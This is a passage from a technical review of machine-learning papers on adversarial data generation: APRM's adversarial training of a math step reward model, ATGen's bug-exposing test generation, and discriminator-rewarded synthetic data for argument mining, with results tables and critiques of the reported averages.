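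Juneja and colleagues don't report how often people agree with the program. The die example also raises doubts about how they applied it. The late version should have failed the limit on edits, because it shares almost no wording with the original step, which only counts the odd and even faces. Better evidence comes from a sample of steps that people had labelled, where APRM agreed with the labels more often than the other reward models did.

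### Keeping the attacks varied

The two models take turns, with five updates each. Half of the steps the reward model trains on are correct originals, and the other half are wrong steps from the current generator and earlier versions of it. As in the three-player GAN, the older examples help prevent forgetting.

A penalty also keeps each model close to its starting point. Juneja and colleagues show that the best generator under this penalty writes a step a with probability proportional to

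$$\pi_0(a)\, e^{V(a)/\tau}$$

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, V is the expected reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the ideal hard-example generator for images. They conclude that the generator can't collapse to a few outputs, since every step keeps some probability. But they set τ to 0.01, so one extra point of reward multiplies a step's relative probability by e^{100}. The guarantee has little practical value at that setting. A separate bonus for varied output seems to matter more, because removing it lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 80.9% in their test.

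### APRM against fixed hard negatives

To test a reward model, Juneja and colleagues had another language model solve problems with its guidance, sampling up to five versions of each step. The table shows the solvers' accuracy in percent on five sets of problems, with the simple mean in the last column. "Fixed hard negatives" is a reward model trained on hard wrong steps that don't adapt to it. ReST-MCTS, the strongest earlier method, gets its training steps by searching through possible solutions. Juneja and colleagues adapted Bukharin and colleagues' method to judge steps.

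| Reward model | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME25 | AMC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solver: GPT-OSS-120B** | | | | | | |
| Bukharin and colleagues, adapted | 89.2 | 62.4 | 77.6 | 87.9 | 63.3 | 76.1 |
| Fixed hard negatives | 91.2 | 69.5 | 79.2 | 91.5 | 68.5 | 80.0 |
| ReST-MCTS | 91.6 | 69.1 | 84.3 | 91.0 | 67.4 | 80.7 |
| APRM | 91.4 | 70.3 | 89.4 | 94.5 | 70.7 | 83.3 |
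| **Solver: Gemma-3-27B** | | | | | | |
| Bukharin and colleagues, adapted | 86.0 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 71.4 | 30.0 | 59.9 |
| Fixed hard negatives | 86.0 | 63.0 | 83.0 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 76.2 |
| ReST-MCTS | 93.2 | 70.3 | 84.3 | 90.6 | 61.2 | 79.9 |
| APRM | 91.4 | 74.4 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 60.8 | 81.8 |

APRM beat fixed hard negatives on every set with both solvers, which supports the case for an adaptive generator. With the larger solver, its lead was ten points on OlympiadBench but less than one on MATH500 and JEEBench.

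The paper's averages exaggerate APRM's lead over ReST-MCTS. With Gemma-3-27B, the paper reports averages of 85.2% for APRM and 72.6% for ReST-MCTS, a gap of 12.6 points. The largest gap on any of the five sets is 6.4 points, so no weighting of the sets could produce that average gap. The abstract reports a lead of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, but simple means across all four solvers tested give 2.3. The results have no error bars.

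The reward model also worked as a training signal. Gemma-3-12B solved 80.0% of MATH500 after training on final answers alone, 83.0% with ReST-MCTS and 86.8% with APRM. On science problems, APRM beat ReST-MCTS with every solver. With Gemma-3-12B, however, a prompting method that explores several lines of reasoning scored 47.6%, higher than APRM's 43.2%.

APRM still misses some errors. It accepted a proof that used a test for alternating series on a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term. It also accepted one that applied Jensen's inequality, which needs a concave function, to a function that isn't concave throughout. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator is too small to produce mistakes of this kind. That fits their finding that a larger generator helped more than a larger reward model.

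### ATGen: running the code to get the label

Computer programs are easier to check than mathematical steps because you can run them. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write test cases that expose bugs. Each test case pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. The model earns one reward if that output matches the output of a known correct solution, and another if the faulty program also fails the test.

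The hard examples here are faulty programs that the current test doesn't catch. To find one, Li and colleagues ask GPT-4o-mini, without training it for the task, for ordinary solutions to the problem, then keep one that passes the current test but fails a set of human-written tests. If the human-written tests are correct, that failure proves the program is wrong. The bugs are natural because they come from attempts to solve the problem. Li and colleagues chose this over asking for deliberate bugs, which might have taught the test writer to look for artificial mistakes.

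In the adaptive version, the program looks for a harder bug only when the test writer has exposed the existing one. Otherwise it keeps the existing bug, which is still hard enough. A test exposes a bug only if its expected output is also correct. The table gives results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Test writer | Right output | Exposes the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6% | 14.4% |
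| UTGen, an earlier method | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| Trained on fixed bugs | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| New bug every time | 75.0% | 34.6% |
| Adaptive | 74.4% | 37.0% |

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of bugs accounts for most of the improvement. The adaptive search for harder bugs added three points. On the hardest third of the bugs, it raised the share caught from 18.4% to 21.1%.

Harder examples were also more likely to have the wrong output. When Li and colleagues allowed 30 attempts instead of 10 to find a bug that escaped the current test, the share of inputs that could expose a bug rose from 48.0% to 49.9%, but the share of tests with the right output fell from 74.1% to 70.7%. Inputs that expose subtle bugs are often unusual cases, for which the right output is hard to work out.

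The tests were useful for choosing between programs. Choosing the program that passed the most tests as the final answer gave a correct program 35.0% of the time with ATGen's tests, 30.7% with UTGen's, and 38.3% with tests written by people.

### Rewarding realism instead of difficulty

A generator may not need to look for hard examples when the main problem is a lack of data. In argument mining, a model identifies the claims and premises in a text and which of them support or attack others. Labelling texts this way by hand is slow, and one standard dataset has only 289 training essays. In *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a generator to write new texts and their labels.

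Their discriminator sees one real example and three generated ones in random order and has to pick out the real one. If it gives the real example a probability of p, the generator's reward is

$$\min\left(-\log(p + \epsilon),\, c\right)$$

where ε is a tiny constant and c caps the reward. When the discriminator is 90% sure of the right answer, the reward is about 0.1. When it can only guess, p is 1/4 and the reward is about 1.4. The argument-mining model plays no part in this, so the generator gets no credit for examples that model finds hard. Because the discriminator sees the labels along with the text, wrong labels can give a generated example away.

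The generator also loses reward if it copies too much from the real example it started from. The training algorithm compares each generated example's reward with those of the others in its group. As the paper describes it, all three examples in a group share the same discriminator reward, so that reward would cancel out and leave only the penalty for copying. The code presumably makes the comparison differently, since continuing to train the discriminator clearly affected the results.

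The table shows results for one of the three argument-mining models tested. Each figure is the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, across three tasks: finding the parts of an argument, classifying them and linking them. The AAEC dataset contains essays, AbstRCT contains medical abstracts and CDCP contains public comments on regulations.

| Training data | AAEC | AbstRCT | CDCP |
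|---|---|---|---|
| **All the real data** | | | |
| Real only | 71.6 | 56.9 | 60.6 |
| With examples from a generator without a discriminator | 70.5 | 54.7 | 59.0 |
| With examples from GPT-4o | 73.4 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| With Zhang and colleagues' examples | 75.9 | 61.7 | 64.5 |
| **5% of the real data** | | | |
| Real only | 45.2 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| With Zhang and colleagues' examples | 53.3 | 51.1 | 48.8 |

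Feedback from the discriminator let an 8-billion-parameter generator beat the much larger GPT-4o, while examples from the same base model without that feedback made the results worse. The score on the full essay data fell from 75.9 to 72.6 when Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator during training, and to 74.2 when they instead dropped the penalty for copying.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the labels more directly, by adding a reward for agreement between the generated labels and those predicted by an argument-mining model trained on the real data. With 5% of the data, this raised the scores on the essays and medical abstracts by about one point each and lowered the score on the public comments by half a point. The added reward also makes hard examples less likely, because it discourages the generator from writing text that the argument-mining model would label incorrectly.
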